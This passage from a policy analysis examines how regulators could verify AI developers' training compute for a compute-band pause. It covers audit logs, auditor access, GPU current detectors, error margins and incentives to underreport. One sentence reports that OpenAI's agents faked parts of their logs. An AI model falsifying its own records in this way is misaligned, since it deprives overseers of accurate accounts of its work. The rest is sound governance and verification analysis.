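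Even a company preparing to sell shares to the public can withhold much of this information. Strauss and O'Reilly point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) that the registration statement Anthropic filed in October left out its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still ask for more disclosure.

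Chip records are most useful for finding runs left off the list. Transformer argues that secret runs are unlikely because of their cost, which is fair for runs above 10^26 operations, but a band floor can be much lower. The next table shows what runs of different sizes would take, assuming 90 days at 40 percent utilization and $1.95 per H100-hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic effectively paid in 2024.

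| Size of the run | H100s needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $135 million |
| 2 × 10^25 (floor if A triggers, width 3) | 6,400 | $27 million |
| 6 × 10^24 (floor if A triggers, width 10) | 1,900 | $8 million |

Many companies could spend $8 million on a training run without attracting attention. The regulator also can't find such a run by watching only the best-known developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five with the most resources together used probably less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Public lists of models are less useful for runs this small, since Epoch AI warns that developers are less likely to document their smaller models. A regulator would most easily miss a developer like D, which has a modest budget and access to a strong model's answers.

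A national regulator also usually can't inspect foreign developers' records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that agreements between states may depend on whether each side can tell that the others are complying. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues describe a design for a worldwide pause that would track chips from the factory onward and then audit supply chains and compute logs, much as tax agencies audit past accounts. They concede that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require modified chips, aren't ready for use.

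### Workload logs and an outside auditor

A developer's own job logs contain far more detail than a cloud bill. The AI Futures Project wants companies to turn those logs into Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, regular reports on how they divide their computing power that outside auditors check. Almost any limit on AI development needs such a system, argues Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on computers that nobody is monitoring. Larsen and Dean describe the procedure in four steps:

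1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs that the first one started.
2. The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Staff and AI tools then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and the company estimates how much of its capacity sat idle.
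3. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. It adds its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one proposal's sample disclosure, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the company's compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. Companies would publish the figures where false statements are punished, starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and moving to financial filings or direct regulation. The proposal predicts that this would make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully themselves.

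Larsen and Dean don't think the basic procedure could withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. But the system they designed exists only as a proposal, and they write that they are not very confident in any given detail of it.

The 6 percent is also an error in estimating how a company divides its compute. A company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research might be doing one very large training run or a thousand small experiments, and a compute band treats those very differently.

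To calculate a model's total training compute, the auditor would have to identify every job that contributed to the model, including work on the earlier models it came from, and apply the counting rule to things like discarded attempts. The proposed log records the model's name for jobs that run a finished model but not for research jobs, which include training. Adding a model-name field to research jobs should be easy.

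Converting chip-hours into operations is harder. A's pretraining took 43.2 million chip-hours. If an auditor knew that figure to within 6 percent but knew only that utilization was between 20 and 60 percent, the total could be anywhere from 2.9 to 9.9 units. To narrow that range, the auditor would need measured utilization, or the parameter and token counts to calculate the total from the model's design. If a law required logging only from its first day, the regulator would have no logs of earlier pretraining for models that companies were still improving.

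The proposal helps more with finding undeclared runs. An auditor who knows how many chips a company has can compare that number with the log, and a large undeclared run would show up as a gap. Lifland describes the auditor's job as confirming both that visible compute does what the company claims and that there is no hidden compute. The comparison would still miss chips that the company borrows or rents without the auditor's knowledge, because they would appear in neither the chip count nor the log.

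Some pieces of the system are in early use. In September Anthropic measured its own compute allocation, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced that outside evaluators would monitor such figures. Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by October 15 the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The compute figures are shares from one cooperative company, measured when no pause depended on them.

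METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, conducted with Redwood Research, shows how a company can limit the auditors it invites. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier, and that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paid for the AI tokens used in the work, worth about $400,000. An auditor who saw only 18 days of A's records would miss most of a 90-day pretraining run. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, but a pause before then would have to rely on whichever auditors the companies accept.

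Logs can also be wrong without any employee intending it, as when OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs.

### Hardware and cryptographic proof

Other methods try to avoid relying on the company's records. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests one that measures the electric current flowing to a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, trained a model or ran a finished one, then fitted a detector to only the idle and finished-model recordings so that any unfamiliar pattern would raise an alarm.

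The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Its weakness is that it relies on a reference recording of the operator's declared work. An incomplete recording causes constant alarms, but a corrupted one can make the monitor miss training without any sign of trouble.

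Once a pause has started, current sensors could help the regulator tell whether a company's chips are training anything. They don't count operations, so they can't supply T. They could also be difficult to use at scale. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, A's 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The per-chip rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm, and an inspector could ignore alarms that didn't appear on many chips at once.

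An auditor could check a declared run by repeating part of it. The developer keeps its training data and copies of the model saved during training, and the auditor reruns a randomly chosen stretch to see if it produces the same result. Repeating 1 percent of A's pretraining would occupy the original 20,000 chips for just under a day. A matching result is good evidence that the declared work happened, but it can't show that A did no other training.

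*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining recomputation with physical monitoring and devices that copy network traffic, for use between two sides that distrust each other. The design would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become viable. These proofs let one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing what was in it, which would suit a developer with a secret training method.

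None of these verification methods is ready for a pause next month. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers working on them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a field developing basic components and pilots. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work.

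### How much error a band can absorb

D's total is a quarter of A's, so a test that binds developers with at least a third of T should leave D out. But if each measured total can be 30 percent too high or too low, which is the European margin, the measured ratio could be anywhere from about 0.13 (0.25 × 0.7 / 1.3) to about 0.46 (0.25 × 1.3 / 0.7). One-third falls within that range, so the regulator could bind D by mistake.

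One wrong figure can change which developers are in the band. If A reports 4.2 units instead of 6, the floor drops from 2 units to 1.4, and D, with 1.5 units, falls inside the band.

The next table shows how much accuracy matters, assuming the same margin of error for both totals. The last column gives the range of true totals that measurement error could put on either side of A's floor.

| Possible error in each total | Measured ratio of D to A | True totals in doubt (units) |
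|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.22 to 0.28 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.20 to 0.31 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.17 to 0.38 | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| 30% | 0.13 to 0.46 | 1.1 to 3.7 |

The regulator would not wrongly bind D as long as neither total was off by more than about 14 percent. Accidental errors are also fairly unlikely to be extreme and in opposite directions. If each error were equally likely to fall anywhere within 30 percent, the regulator would wrongly bind D about one time in seven.

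A width of 10 would remove the doubt about D, because even the lowest measured ratio, 0.13, is above 0.1. Developers with true totals between about 0.3 and 1.1 units would then be in doubt instead.

A regulator doesn't need equally accurate counts for every developer. If the band has a width of 3 and reported counts are off by at most 30 percent, B, C and E are certain to be inside it. Only D's status is in doubt, so the auditors could start with A and D.

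### Incentives, secrecy and penalties

Developers that misreport their compute on purpose will mostly report too little, while accidental errors can go either way. The triggering developer, A, prefers a low T because it stops more rivals, and each rival gains by underreporting its own total. Among companies, only the rivals have a reason to argue that A's figure is too small, and they can't see A's records.

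If every company understated its total by the same proportion, the same companies would fall within the band, since the errors cancel in the ratio. If all the totals were 30 percent low, A would report 4.2 units and D 1.05, and D would still be below the floor of 1.4. The errors would not cancel under a fixed minimum, and D's reported 1.05 units would be barely above a minimum of 10^25. The band could cover the wrong companies if one company understated its total by a larger proportion than another.

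An auditor should look mainly for work that a company has left out of its count. It would also help to make developers file the total training compute for each large model when they finish training it. A company that then revised its figure on the first day of a pause would have to explain why.

Developers resist publishing these figures. Anthropic treats compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and offers evaluators access to it instead. The concern is reasonable, because a competitor who knows a model's total training compute and can test the model learns how efficient its developer's methods are.

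The Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler et al., 2026) argues that companies should have to publish their compute totals, which they already know. Without them, the public can't tell how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Publication would also let researchers and rivals challenge an implausible T, which they can't do under a confidential system.

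Legislators are more likely to settle for confidential filing. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. A regulator could hold the totals in confidence, calculate the floor and announce only which companies must stop. But a company ordered to halt its training runs will want to see T, the number behind the order. The regulator could let a neutral expert, or lawyers bound to secrecy, examine it on the company's behalf, as courts do in disputes over trade secrets.

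Companies can falsify any of the records that auditors use, so the penalty for a false total has to outweigh the gain from it. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law treats as large. Alaga and Schuett thought a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions, so a company might accept the fine in order to keep training. The European maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million, which is larger but still small next to the possible losses. A rule could instead lengthen the pause for any developer that misreports.

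Whistleblowers may deter false reports more than fines do, because many people know roughly how large a training run was. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. The engineers who schedule the chips and the accountants who pay for them are probably better placed to notice a false total. A pause law would need to protect those employees too, along with their counterparts at the cloud companies.
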